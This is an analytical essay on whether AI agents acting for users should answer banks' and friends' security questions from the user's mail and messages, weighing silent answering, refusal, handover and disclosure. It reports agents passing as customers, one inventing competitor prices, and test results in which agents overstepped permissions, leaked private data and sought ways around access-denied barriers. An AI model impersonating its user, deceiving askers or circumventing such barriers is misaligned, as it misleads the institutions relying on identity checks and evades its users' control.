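# Should an AI agent answer security questions from its user's private memories?

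## Challenge questions and how an AI agent comes to hold the answers

Knowledge-based authentication checks who someone is by testing what they know about their own life or records. Banks, insurers, phone companies and websites use it when a customer calls, forgets a password or does something that looks unusual. The questions are called challenge questions, and the stock example is the name of a first pet. The US government's description, in the Department of Energy's *Knowledge Based Authentication*, also covers information that an agency sent the person in advance and questions drawn from any personal records the agency can reach, such as previous addresses.

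An AI agent is an AI system that acts for a person, its user, by doing things like searching mail, filling in forms and making phone calls. The person or organisation that asks a security question and relies on the answer (the asker) expects only the user to remember it. Many agents can read the user's email, messages and history, so they can often find the answer. People disagree about whether the agent should then answer as the user would, refuse, pass the question to the user, or say that it is an agent and show proof of permission.

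### Fixed, generated and autobiographical questions

A fixed question, which the industry calls static, has an answer that the user set in advance and that rarely changes. Typical examples are "What was your first pet's name?" and "What street did you grow up on?" The user usually picks these questions when opening the account, and the company later compares the answer it receives with the one it stored.

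A generated question, which the trade calls dynamic, is one the asker creates during the check from loans, payments, addresses or other records. *What Is KBA (Knowledge-Based Authentication)?* (Porter, 2026), an explainer for the trade publication CX Today, gives as examples "What was the amount of your car loan in 2018?" and "Which bank issued your mortgage?" Call-centre staff also use the term "out of wallet" for questions that a thief could not answer from the contents of a stolen wallet.

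Autobiographical questions are generated questions about recent events in a person's life. Examples are "Whom did you call yesterday?" and "Where were you at three o'clock on Tuesday?" Researchers have built them from browsing history, calendars, email and phone use. *Designing challenge questions for location‐based authentication systems* (2015) based them on volunteers' movements. An app on each volunteer's phone recorded nearby Wi-Fi points every two minutes, and software worked out where the person had been. It favoured questions about rarely visited places, on the theory that a first visit to a restaurant is easier to remember, and harder for an outsider to guess, than the daily trip to work. The design depends on a stored record of the user's movements, and an agent may be able to read that record too.

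### Who is speaking, with what permission, and whether a human

A correct answer directly shows only that the speaker has that information. An employee who hears the right pet's name infers that the speaker is the customer and, since customers may give instructions about their own accounts, that the speaker has permission. Employees rarely had to consider whether the speaker was human, because no machine could carry on the conversation.

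Knowing the answers to security questions, having permission to act on an account, and being the customer are separate matters, and they were separate long before AI. A customer's former husband may know every answer and have no permission at all. A daughter with a power of attorney has permission to act for her mother, but her mother is still the customer. An AI agent honestly carrying out a task for its user is in the daughter's position, except that it is not a person and can often pass the test meant for the customer.

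Porter argues that call centres should therefore test a caller's permission instead of their identity. Scott (2026), in *AI Customers Are Here. Is Your Contact Center Ready to Serve Them?*, agrees that the call centre needs to know whether the caller may act on the account, and within what limits. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that panellists at a banking conference raised the same problem, as well as the question of who bears the loss when an authorised agent makes a mistake.

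A CAPTCHA, the puzzle of warped letters or street photographs on a website, tests whether a visitor is human but doesn't identify the person. Some organizations that ask security questions also care whether a human is answering. Fidelis Care (2026), a US health insurer, tells medical providers that its staff may verify protected health information only with a live person, so a program can't pass even if it has all the right answers.

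### From the question to the answer

Suppose an agent with access to its user's mailbox is on the phone for the user, and a bank employee asks which hotel the customer paid for in March. Speech recognition turns the question into text. The agent's language model reads that text along with the conversation so far, and determines that it lacks the answer but that the mailbox may contain it. It writes a search, perhaps "hotel receipt" limited to March, and sends it to the mail service. The agent then opens the most likely match from the results and finds the hotel's name. A careful agent also looks for a card notification, since people often book in one month and pay in another. The agent then writes a reply and a synthetic voice speaks it, after a pause of a few seconds that the employee may notice.

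A first pet's name is harder to find because it isn't routinely recorded. It might turn up in an old message to a sister, in a vet's invoice, or in a note where the user keeps security answers. The agent may find two pets and have to guess which came first. Some users register a false answer for safety, so the pet's real name would be the wrong answer. Searching the mailbox also exposes the agent to text that other people wrote, some of which may be there to make it act against its user, an attack called prompt injection.

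Often the user supplies the answers beforehand. The reporter in Business Insider's *I made a voice agent to call my internet provider* (2025) spent about an hour cloning their voice from a radio interview and loading the account details into an agent, which could use them throughout the call. When the reporter tried something similar with a bank six months earlier, they had to record each likely reply as a separate audio file and press play at the right moment.

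The trade press tends to exaggerate how much an agent can reach. An agent with a customer's login sees what the customer sees, and a bank does not normally show customers their stored answers after they log in. Porter, who writes of "database-level access", therefore seems wrong about the ordinary case in holding that an agent with delegated access to an account can get at the fixed answers stored in the company's own system. Kishan Chetan, who runs customer-service software at Salesforce, is more modest. Rijo (2026) reports in *Salesforce says personal AI agents will add call center traffic* that Chetan expects a personal agent to have the inbox and whatever the user has told it, but to lack "the full picture of their relationship with a business". The agent has the user's own copy of the records, which is incomplete.

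People answering from memory reconstruct the answer, hesitate, correct themselves, and fairly often fail. *Designing challenge questions* cites a study by Schechter and colleagues in which 20% of 130 participants forgot their answers within six months. Porter notes that staff and fraud systems check for hesitation, and that a caller who replies too quickly or too perfectly may look suspicious. An agent searches stored messages instead, so it can pick the wrong message and name the wrong hotel without hesitating.

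Still, Porter draws the contrast too sharply. A customer with a smartphone can put the bank on speaker and search the same mailbox, and plenty of people presumably do. An employee who heard the right hotel never knew whether the customer had remembered it or looked it up. When an agent makes the call, the agent does the looking up instead of the customer.

### Two cases and the possible responses

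In case A, a user asks the agent to dispute a charge on a bank card, and the agent phones the bank. The employee asks a fixed question, the name of the customer's first pet, and a generated one, the hotel the customer paid for in March. The agent can find both answers, and the user did ask for the errand. Brinsmead, writing in *Who's Really Calling?* for Reality Defender, a company that sells synthetic-voice detection, lists disputed charges among the jobs that agents already do by phone for real customers.

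In case B, the agent is handling the user's messages. A friend notices something odd in the tone and asks, "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" The answer is in the user's thank-you message, which is still in the chat history. The friend wants to know whether the user is the one writing, and has no policy to follow or account to protect.

The agent can respond in several ways:

- *Silent answering.* The agent gives the pet's name and the hotel, or names the present, and lets the asker believe that the user is speaking.
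- *Refusal.* The agent declines to answer. The dispute probably stalls, and the friend probably becomes more suspicious.
- *Handover.* The agent stops and lets the user answer in person, by bringing the user onto the call or by leaving the friend's message for the user to deal with.
- *Disclosure without an answer.* The agent says that it is an agent acting for the user, and leaves the asker to decide what to do. It may also offer a delegated credential, a checkable token that names both the user and the agent and states what the agent may do.
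- *Disclosure with an answer.* The agent says what it is and answers anyway, so that the asker can judge the answer knowing where it came from.

Suppose the agent privately asks the user for the pet's name and repeats it to the bank as though the customer were talking. Although the answer came from the user's memory, this is silent answering rather than handover, because the bank still believes that it is speaking to the customer.

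### The call to an unnamed US bank

Something close to case A has already happened, if the trade press report is correct. Porter reported in January 2026 that an AI agent had called a major US bank to negotiate a debt for a genuine customer. The employee had no policy for such a caller, asked the usual questions and completed the transaction. According to Porter, the bank's staff realised only afterwards that they had been dealing with software. Porter names neither the bank nor the source of the story.

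In *AI is calling. How do you answer?*, a podcast from the call-centre company TTEC, the company's Alfredo Rizzo describes what appears to be the same call. A large financial-services client brought it to TTEC "in the summer", evidently that of 2025. The client's employee spent about two minutes asking authentication questions, including out-of-wallet ones, and the AI answered them all. The AI then bargained for about twenty minutes, got the settlement amount reduced and kept the client from reporting the customer to the credit bureaus.

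If Porter is right, the agent passed for the customer. But Rizzo says the client's staff suspected fraud at first and the employee was unsure whether to serve the caller at all, before they decided to go ahead. If Rizzo is right, an employee who already doubted that the caller was human went ahead because its answers were correct, which is arguably more striking. Neither reports whether the agent ever said it was an AI.

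CX Today returned to the story in February, in two articles sponsored by TTEC Digital, a TTEC business. One of them, *The Inversion* (Scott, 2026), quotes TTEC Digital's Wayne Kay and traces the agent to "Kickoff", a debt service with over a million consumers. This is almost certainly Kikoff, a San Francisco credit-building company. Kikoff (2025) announced a voice agent that negotiates with debt collectors on its users' behalf, trained on thousands of hours of human negotiation calls. The match makes the story somewhat more credible. It also suggests how the agent could have known the answers, though nobody reports this. A credit-building company plausibly holds much of the history that out-of-wallet questions draw on, and would not have needed to search anyone's mailbox.

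The several versions of this story quite possibly all come from one firm, which sells workshops on preparing for AI callers. The bank does not comment publicly in any of them. The Business Insider test is better evidence on the narrower question of whether staff notice that a caller is an AI, although Reality Defender, which has its own product to sell, helped the reporter set it up. The agent argued with the internet provider's employee for five minutes and invented competitors' prices. It failed to get the bill lowered, but the employee showed no sign of suspecting anything.

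### How many such calls reach call centres

The available figures come mostly from companies that sell detection, and they vary a good deal. Male (2026), in *Agentic AI bots aren't the enemy*, puts AI agents at 3–5% of inbound calls across Reality Defender's customers in November 2026, and considers most of them legitimate. Brinsmead gives 15–20% at peak times for some centres that serve other businesses. Reality Defender's *Hear the synthetic signal before access or money moves* reports a much lower rate at one global bank in 2024, with about 960 synthetic-voice calls among more than 1.7 million, or roughly one in 1,800. These figures don't establish a growth trend, because they describe different organisations and perhaps different things, since a synthetic voice may belong to a fraudster as easily as to a customer's agent.

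Male also gives a reason to treat the 3–5% figure with caution. In Male's example, a call centre receives a million calls a month, 2% of them from AI agents, and its detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 3% of humans. The detector therefore flags 19,000 agents and 29,400 people. Male uses this example to warn against hanging up on flagged callers, most of whom would be human. But the flags also add up to 4.8% of all calls, more than double the true share of AI agents. Male does not say whether Reality Defender corrected its percentage for false alarms.

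Forecasts have not helped much. The research firm Gartner (2023) predicted that "machine customers", which included smart devices as well as assistants, would make 20% of inbound customer-service contacts by 2026. CX Today's *50% of CEOs Have or Plan to Develop a Strategy* later found no official data on whether this was happening. In October 2026 Salesforce predicted that personal agents would create more calls than they save, but Rijo points out that the company gave no call volumes, survey or date to support this.

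Demand from users is easier to document. In a survey of 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, Gartner (2026) found that 58% of those who use generative AI had used it to complete a task on their behalf. Perhaps few of those tasks involved a phone call, let alone a challenge question. Many of the calls that agents do make are routine calls between businesses, such as when a clinic's software checks with an insurer whether a patient has cover. Others are attempts at fraud. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Voice and Virtual Meeting Fraud Surges 1000%+* reports, using data from the voice-security firm Pindrop, that bots made over half of all fraud attempts at one US healthcare provider. Scott writes that when Kay described the bank's call to a room of call-centre managers, the general view was that they would probably have assumed fraud and hung up.

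## The case for answering on the user's behalf

In case A, the disputed charge is on the user's own card. The user could phone the bank, give the pet's name and the hotel, and ask for the money back. People who think an agent should give those answers argue that it asks for nothing the user couldn't ask for personally, so a bank that turns the agent away is in effect turning away its own customer.

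### The user's entitlement

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, defend what they call the delegation principle, which holds that anyone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authenticated agent, with "a strong presumption against that access being blocked". They are concerned with websites that block automated visitors, not bank employees who ask security questions, but they list challenging unfair charges among the things an agent could do for its user.

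Pattison and colleagues compare the agent to a patient's surrogate, the person who makes medical decisions when the patient can't. The surrogate claims no rights of their own and acts on the patient's authority, so a hospital that ignored the surrogate would be overriding the patient. Pattison and colleagues also compare the agent to a web browser. A website shouldn't make access depend on which browser a customer uses, and in their view an agent is also a tool the customer has chosen.

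One objection is that companies already forbid customers to lend their accounts to other people, and few of us find this outrageous. Pattison and colleagues reply that a friend who borrows a login gets something they would otherwise have paid for, whereas an agent was never going to be a paying customer. This reply works well for a film service but much less well for a bank, whose worry about a stranger on the phone has nothing to do with lost subscriptions.

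Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, give the entitlement a tighter definition. A delegation right, as they use the term, is an account holder's right to authorise an automated proxy to use privileges that the account holder already has. It has four parts:

- *Revocable.* The user can withdraw the permission and end the agent's access.
- *Identity-preserving.* The user remains the account holder, and the agent acts as the user's representative.
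- *Scope-limited.* The agent can do only what the user may do and has authorised.
- *Mode-specific.* The right concerns how the user exercises an existing power, by hand or through software, and adds no new powers.

Case A easily fits this, and the only difference is that software speaks instead of a person. The user can stop the agent at any time, the dispute remains the user's, and the agent is allowed to contest the charge but not to take out a loan.

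Zhang and Xu also have an economic reason for protecting such a right. In their model, a user, an agent's developer and a platform each invest before they know how the gains will be divided. If the platform can shut agents out at will, users and developers expect to lose part of their investment, so they invest less. But if users have an unconditional right to send agents, developers neglect harms to other people. Zhang and Xu therefore favour certified delegation, in which the platform must admit agents that meet a safety standard and may refuse the rest. Their simulations use illustrative numbers, so they don't measure real incentives. It is legally unsettled whether the user's permission is enough, and Amazon's suit against Perplexity over its shopping agent is one of the cases testing this.

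### What people already do for each other

People have long handled each other's accounts, often with a borrowed password. Foong, Zakaria and colleagues (2025), in *The Prevalence and Predictors of Digital Proxy Behavior in the United States*, surveyed 657 American adults and found that 49% had helped another adult with online financial or medical accounts. Some had a joint account or their own login, but 146 people, or 22% of the sample, had helped without either.

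That 22% includes people who merely sat beside a parent and explained the screen. More than half of the 146 knew the other person's username and password, which comes to roughly one in ten of everyone surveyed. And 34 had used the account when its owner wasn't there. (The paper calls this about a third of the informal helpers, but 34 out of 146 is nearer a quarter.)

Patient portals, the websites where patients read test results and write to their doctors, provide closer evidence because researchers can examine the messages. *Patient Portals to Support Care Partner Engagement in Adolescent and Adult Populations* (Gleason, Peereboom and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 41 studies. All six that looked at registration on adult accounts found that fewer than 3% had a registered carer. Yet in two studies, of people with diabetes and people aged 85 or over, carers using the patient's login wrote between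 20% and 60% of the messages. Two other studies found lower shares, one of them under 5%. Doctors see the patient's name on these messages, so this is the nearest human equivalent of silent answering. In one of the reviewed studies, 45% of hospital staff endorsed patients sharing their login with a carer.

A later study, *A Multisite Demonstration of Shared Access to Older Adults' Patient Portals* (Gleason, DesRoches and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 91 carers, mostly spouses and adult children, at three US health organisations. Forty-eight logged in as the patient, 31 used their own login, and 12 did both. Only 15% of the patients and carers invited responded, so the proportions are rough.

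Banking looks similar. *If I Needed Someone* (Lees, 2025), a report for the UK's Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, reports that 22% of people with mental health problems have shared a PIN or online login. In Canada, *Unofficial Proxies* (Latulipe, Dsouza and Cumbers, 2022) found that relatives and friends who help older adults with online banking often know the older adults' login details. *Beyond the 'Unofficial Proxy'* (2025) describes a UK repeat of Canadian research, in which older people again got most of their help through unofficial means such as shared logins.

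Many families, then, see nothing wrong with a daughter typing her mother's password, and it would be odd to hold software to a stricter standard than the daughter. But these studies are mostly about logins, and typing a password that a parent has handed over seems a smaller step than telling a bank employee, in the parent's name, what the parent's first pet was called. A chart in Lees does list impersonation next to sharing a PIN among the workarounds people use. Common practice is also weaker evidence of approval than it looks, since many helpers may share a password only because nobody has offered them anything better.

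### Who pays when an agent refuses

An agent's refusal is a minor inconvenience for a user who can phone and answer the questions in person, but a user who forgets things or can't face the call may never raise the dispute.

For *Access Essentials*, Holkar, Evans and Langston (2018) commissioned a poll of 2,078 people in the UK. Among those who had experienced mental health problems, 54% had serious difficulty using the telephone, compared with 32% of everyone else. In a separate survey of people who had experienced such problems, 46% said they found it difficult to log in to accounts when unwell. Holkar and colleagues name unreliable memory as one cause of trouble with accounts and list identity checks among the barriers.

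A ramp lets a wheelchair user board a train, but a passenger who then has nowhere comfortable to sit still gets worse service than everyone else. On this view of access, a bank should ask whether customers with poor memories get results as good as other customers do. Security questions fail these customers because the bank treats forgetting an answer as a sign of being someone else. The problem isn't confined to people who are ill, since participants in the study by Schechter and colleagues forgot a fifth of their own answers within six months. An agent that hands the question back to the user doesn't help a user who can't remember the answer.

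The main official ways to get help with money in the UK are a power of attorney and a third party mandate, which lets a named person do certain things on an account at one bank. These can be difficult to use. Lees checked the websites of 18 banks and building societies and found mandates on 13. Of the people who had handled someone else's finances through an authorised route, 39% had had a bad experience, most often with poorly trained staff. One customer, ill in hospital, described an attorney who had to go to the branch three times even though the bank had already seen the original document. Formal arrangements may also give the helper more control than the person wants, particularly if the person is well for most of the year.

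An agent can do a single errand and then stop, and it has no use for the user's money. People who share a login with a relative can't count on that. The Independent's *More tools needed to help people share money management* reports that one participant in Lees's research was "coerced" into handing over thousands of pounds to someone they had thought they could trust. Letting agents answer could also be fairer. Wealthy people have long paid assistants, brokers and lawyers to deal with institutions for them, and Pattison and colleagues expect agents to bring some of that help to everyone else.

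When Foong and colleagues asked helpers why their help was needed, the leading reasons were that the other person didn't know the technology, saw the task as difficult, or found the app hard to use. Physical and cognitive limitations ranked lower. Presumably most people who send an agent to phone the bank could make the call themselves but would rather not sit on hold. The accessibility argument is strong for those who can't, and it gives banks a good reason to accommodate agents. But an agent can ask for that accommodation openly, as a passenger who needs a ramp does, and saying that it is an AI reveals nothing about its user's health.

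### Permission to act and permission to pass as the user

The better of Pattison's two comparisons is with a surrogate, and it counts against an agent answering without disclosing that it isn't the user. A patient's daughter acting as a surrogate tells the doctor who she is and then speaks for her mother, and the doctor listens because of that relationship. If she phoned the ward pretending to be her mother, she wouldn't be acting as a surrogate, even if she said exactly what her mother wanted.

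Browsers fill in saved passwords every day and websites allow it, so the browser seems a more promising comparison, but the customer is normally sitting in front of it. The bank asks about the first pet to check whether the customer is on the line, and in case A the customer isn't.

Pattison and colleagues' second principle, transparency, requires agents to identify both themselves and the people who authorised them, which rules out an agent passing for its user. This is because a company can't be expected to honour a delegation it can't see, when an agent that uses a customer's valid login without identifying itself looks just like a malicious bot. Their one concession to privacy is that where a person could visit a site anonymously, the agent may show that someone has authorised it without saying who.

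Under their third principle, proportional restriction, a company may restrict agents only to deal with a concrete risk. The restriction must serve that aim, there must be no milder way to achieve it, and its drawbacks must not outweigh its benefits. The grounds they accept include preventing fraud and stopping an agent from doing what would be unlawful for its user, such as fraudulent misrepresentation. Silent answering may or may not legally amount to that, but a bank has a much better reason to exclude an agent that poses as the customer than one that doesn't.

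By "identity-preserving", Zhang and Xu mean that the user stays the account holder and the agent remains a representative, not that the agent may borrow the user's identity. They also say that a delegation right does not cover circumventing authentication. Security questions exist to establish that the customer is speaking, so a defender of silent answering would seem too hasty in objecting that an agent circumvents nothing when it gives the right answer. Certified delegation also depends on auditing, and a bank can hardly audit an agent it doesn't know about.

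Case B is even harder for this argument because a user has no entitlement against a friend who wants to know who is writing, as they would against a bank. Zhang and Xu themselves treat messaging as more delicate than shopping, partly because people may no longer be able to tell whether the sender meant what a message says.

Researchers who study carers also want openness. Wolff, Dukhanin and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Access to Patient Portals for Older Adults*, point out that using the patient's login hides whether and when a carer is involved. A separate login gives the patient more control and the carer more legitimacy. Latulipe and Havens (2024), in *Password sharing is common for older adults*, blame banks for not providing a better way for carers to help. They recommend separate accounts for helpers, with limits such as allowing payments only to existing payees, so that carers "don't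 have to impersonate an older adult just to help pay some bills" (quoted from Fitzhugh's reprint of the article).

*Insights Into Older Adult Patient Concerns Around the Caregiver Proxy Portal Use* (Latulipe, Quandt and colleagues, 2018), which reports interviews with ten older patients on low incomes, suggests letting a carer log in with the patient's password and then say who they are. The portal would let the carer continue, urge them to get their own account, and send the patient a message about setting one up. The researchers admit that this might seem to condone password sharing, but it lets the carer finish the task without misleading anyone. An agent can do the same on the phone by telling the bank employee that it is an AI calling for the customer and then naming the hotel. The employee can accept the answer, ask for something more, or ring the customer. The arguments from entitlement,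 custom and accessibility support this at least as well as they support answering without disclosing that the caller is an AI, provided that the employee stays on the line.

### When disclosure ends the task

Employees often won't deal with an agent that says it is an AI. Most of the call-centre managers who heard about the bank's AI caller thought they would have hung up, and Fidelis Care's staff will verify protected health information only with a live person. Pattison and colleagues describe an AI agent called TomWikiAssist that began editing Wikipedia in March 2026. Volunteers flagged it, and after it identified itself as an AI, Wikipedia banned it.

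The best defence of silent answering starts from the fact that disclosure is currently one-sided. Under Pattison's principles, agents say what they are, and in return companies publish their rules for admitting agents and admit them unless there is a concrete reason not to. Companies never agreed to this, so when an agent discloses today, the user bears all the consequences. The users most affected are those who can't make the call themselves. People already reason this way about human helpers. *Patient Portals Fail to Collect Structured Information About Who Else is Involved*, by Salmi, Peereboom and colleagues (2024), describes official routes so limited or onerous that patients and carers work around them. If a bank gives a daughter no way to help her mother, few people would blame her for using her mother's password, and it isn't obvious why an agent should be held to a stricter standard.

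This argument is serious, but it covers fewer cases than it first appears to. An agent that never says it is an AI can't find out whether disclosure would have worked. In Rizzo's account of the call to the US bank, the staff suspected fraud and served the caller anyway, so even an openly artificial caller might have got through. The party asking is also sometimes right to end the task. Pattison and colleagues think Wikipedia's ban was compatible with their principles, because a flood of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who check its pages. A bank that hangs up on every declared agent has less justification, since it could ring the customer back or ask for confirmation in its app.

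The user of such a bank has a fair complaint, and official guidance in the UK gives it some support. Under guidance from the financial regulator, which Lees quotes, firms should give an authorised helper "the same level of support" as the customer. The guidance refers to a "person", so it may not cover software. Even if the complaint is fair, the agent would still be pretending to be the customer, and the user could lose their account if the bank found out. According to The Independent, some participants in Lees's research already feared this would happen because of informal help from people they trusted.

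Agents that don't disclose that they are AIs may also help to keep banks from developing a proper route for them. The three health organisations in the 2025 study by Gleason and colleagues spent a year promoting separate logins for carers, with brochures, posters and reminders from staff. In the six months before the campaign, 0.7% of patients without a registered carer gained one, compared with 0.6% in the six months after it. The organisation with the most registrations had warned people writing under a patient's name that it might deactivate the account. It was also a geriatric service, whose patients may have needed more help, so the warning can't be assumed to explain the whole difference. Borrowing the patient's password was easy, and most carers had little reason to register. A bank has just as little reason to create separate access for AI callers if they all pass as customers.

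## The case for refusing, or for handing the question to the user

People who think an agent shouldn't answer security questions argue that a bank asks about a customer's first pet in order to bring the customer into the conversation. An answer from anyone else defeats that purpose, even when it is correct and the customer has allowed it. Similarly, a school register is wrong if a friend answers for a pupil who is still on the bus, even if the pupil asked for the favour.

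Someone can hold this view and still accept most of the case for delegation. In case A, the agent can phone the bank, explain the disputed charge and argue for the refund, leaving only the identity check to the user.

The premise that the bank wants the customer in person fits some checks better than others. An employee working through a script may not care who answers, as long as the answer matches the one on the screen. But the agent usually can't tell whether it has reached such an employee. If it wrongly assumes that the customer must answer, the user loses a few minutes, but if it wrongly assumes that anyone will do, the bank is misled about who is on the line.

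### Refusal and handover

Refusing ends the task, whereas handing the question to the user lets the agent continue once the user has answered. Refusal is simpler because the agent doesn't have to reach anyone and gives every asker the same reply, however clever their story. But the user has to start again, and the bank gains nothing it wouldn't also get from a handover. When the user can be reached, there seems little reason to refuse instead of handing over the question.

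OpenAI's products have moved in this direction. When the company launched ChatGPT agent, a browsing agent it has since retired, a spokesperson told Sherwood News that OpenAI had trained it to refuse high-risk tasks like banking. The company's later cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, at first refused even more. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* warned users that the browser accepted no credentials and that a task would stop if a site required a login. By August, Notebookcheck was reporting that the browser could pause at a login page and show the user a form to fill in. OpenAI probably made the change because so many errands involve an account.

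### How a handover would work in case A

The help pages that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish for these agents deal with browsers, not phone calls. On the phone to the bank, a handover could go like this:

1. The employee asks for the name of the customer's first pet. The agent recognises an identity check and stops before it searches the mailbox.
2. The agent tells the employee that it is an AI and that it is fetching the customer. Otherwise the employee may take the silence for a fault. If the agent speaks in a clone of the user's voice, the employee might not even notice the change of speaker.
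3. The agent notifies the user, naming the bank, the number it dialled and the reason for the call. It doesn't suggest an answer.
4. The user joins the call, and the app cuts off the agent's access to the audio and stops any recording or transcript.
5. The user answers, and the employee accepts the answer or asks something else.
6. The user gives the call back. The app tells the agent only that the check is over, and the agent returns to the disputed charge.

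Cutting off the audio matters more for the pet's name than for a one-time code, which soon expires. The pet's name will still open the account in ten years. If the name goes into the agent's transcript, the agent could use it the next time a bank asks, without involving the user.

Telling the agent not to reuse the answer would protect the user less than keeping the answer out of the agent's reach. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test of this kind of restraint in "dots", OpenAI's always-on agents, which can follow up by email and text message. The test gave a dot a series of related tasks in one persistent environment and often changed what the dot was allowed to do without telling it. The dot overstepped in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. OpenAI rated these lapses as moderate, and its examples include carrying information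 from one task into an unrelated one.

Still, the app can't hide an answer that the agent can already find in the user's messages or mail. The pet's name may be in an old message to a sister, and the hotel receipt is already in the mailbox. Handing over such a question can involve the user in the exchange, but it can't keep the answer secret from the agent.

### What current products do at a login

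OpenAI's cloud browser now follows a similar sequence. According to the current version of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent pauses at a supported sign-in page, and a separate model checks the request for signs of phishing. The user can inspect the web address and the live site before typing a username and password into a secure form. These go straight to the remote browser, and the agent's model can't see them. The user may also have to enter a two-factor or security code, which OpenAI doesn't list among the things the model can't see.

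After the login, the agent resumes. The user stays signed in until the session expires, so one handover may cover later tasks that the user hadn't thought of when typing the password. In the phone call, by contrast, the employee knows when the customer has left and the agent has come back.

ChatGPT agent used the cruder method of asking the user to take over the whole browser, and it captured no screenshots while the user was in control. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the agent sometimes couldn't pick up where it had left off and might have to ask again. That is a nuisance in a browser, but on the phone it could leave a bank employee without a reply.

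In the user's own copy of Chrome, Google's agent can have Google Password Manager sign in, with the user's permission and without receiving the password. In a remote browser, it stops at the login until the user takes over, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Chrome also asks the user to confirm before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites. This check compares the address with a fixed list (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*), so it doesn't depend on the model to identify sensitive sites.

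Anthropic's rules for Claude in Chrome, its browser extension, are less clear. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists "inputting sensitive data" among prohibited actions, but the same page also says Claude asks the user to confirm before entering sensitive information. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* also requires explicit permission for this, which suggests that Claude may do it if the user agrees. If the pet's name counts as sensitive, these rules conflict on whether Claude should refuse to type it or ask first.

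The extension also takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, and whatever is visible there becomes part of the conversation. Websites usually mask passwords but may leave the answers to security questions visible, so a user who types an answer in one of those tabs to keep it private could reveal it to Claude.

A password manager can keep some secrets out of those screenshots. Android Authority reports that with the 1Password integration, the user sees which login Claude is requesting and why, and approves the request with a fingerprint or face scan. 1Password then fills in the details. Anthropic says that Claude can't see the passwords or one-time codes. But the integration supports only usernames, passwords and one-time passwords, so it doesn't cover the answer to a security question about a pet.

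### A yes from the user is not a handover

None of these companies' pages gives a specific rule for security questions. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, comes closest. It classes passwords, one-time codes, financial information and things the agent has remembered about the user as sensitive data. Under the guide, an agent should never guess such data and should use only what the user has provided or explicitly authorised. The guide also treats typing such data into a form as sending it.

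Under these rules, the agent in case A couldn't guess which of two pets came first. It also couldn't name the hotel just because it had found a receipt, unless the user had already approved that use of the information. It would have to tell the user what it was about to share, with whom and why. If the user said yes, the agent could give the answer itself.

The bank would then have an answer that the customer had approved, but it still wouldn't have spoken to the customer. Confirmation protects users from their own agents, as OpenAI intended. If the agent passes for the customer, the bank doesn't learn that anyone confirmed the answer. The guide requires the agent to hand over to the user in very few cases, such as the final step of changing a password. For an ordinary login, the user's original instruction can be enough.

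### How often agents stop and ask

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how reliably the company's models asked for confirmation while using a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol, then the flagship, scored 0.98 on financial transactions, 0.99 on high-stakes communication and 0.93 on other confirmations. OpenAI doesn't describe the tasks or the scoring. If the scores are shares of cases, Sol got about one in fourteen of the other confirmations wrong.

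The Astra card describes a harder test in more detail. OpenAI tested its models in realistic office software, including email, messaging, web browsing and sales tools. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when the agent must stop for the user's approval.

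| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Private data leaked | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped Sol a great deal. It did little for Astra, a newer model that OpenAI had trained to be careful with consequential actions and that was already much safer without it. Astra did no better with the policy on leaks of private data, the category closest to giving away a security answer. Sol's 7.4% for unauthorised transactions also looks poor compared with its score of 0.98 in the earlier test, presumably because the office tasks were designed to cause mistakes.

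Another test in the Astra card more closely resembles an agent meeting an identity check. Each run began just after the agent had hit a barrier such as an access-denied error, and OpenAI counted how often the agent looked for a way around it. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts. But an agent trying to finish its task has even less reason to treat a security question as a barrier, because the question prompts it for an answer rather than signalling it to stop, as an access-denied error does.

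Neither card has a separate score for identity checks. The blogger thezvi wrote in *GPT 5.5* that an earlier model's high confirmation scores may not carry over to situations nobody thought to test, and that concern applies here too.

### When the user can't be reached or can't answer

People use agents partly so that they can do something else. OpenAI's cloud browser keeps working after the user has closed the computer, and it can leave a login page open until the user returns. A bank employee on a call won't wait that long, so if the user is asleep or on a plane, handing them the question has the same effect as refusing to answer it.

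The agent can avoid some of this by warning the user before dialling that the bank will probably ask security questions, and by calling when the user is free. For most confirmations, OpenAI's developer guide instead recommends doing as much of the task as possible before asking. That makes sense in a browser, where a page can stay open, but on the phone it keeps the bank employee waiting while the agent looks for the user. If the user still can't be reached, the agent can ask the bank to ring back, since most disputes over a card charge can wait until morning. Case B is easier still, because friends are used to waiting for a reply.

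Handover is a more serious problem for users who forget their answers or can't cope with phone calls, because it puts them back on the phone at the hardest point of the call. If someone holds power of attorney for the user, the agent could fetch that person instead, and they would identify themselves to the bank, but many users have nobody in that position. Defenders of handover should probably concede that it fails these users, and that the bank needs to offer them another way to confirm their identity, such as a button in its app.

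### Whether people read what they approve

Another objection is that people stop reading requests if they get too many of them. A user whose agent interrupts them twenty times a day gets used to pressing "allow", and does the same when a request matters.

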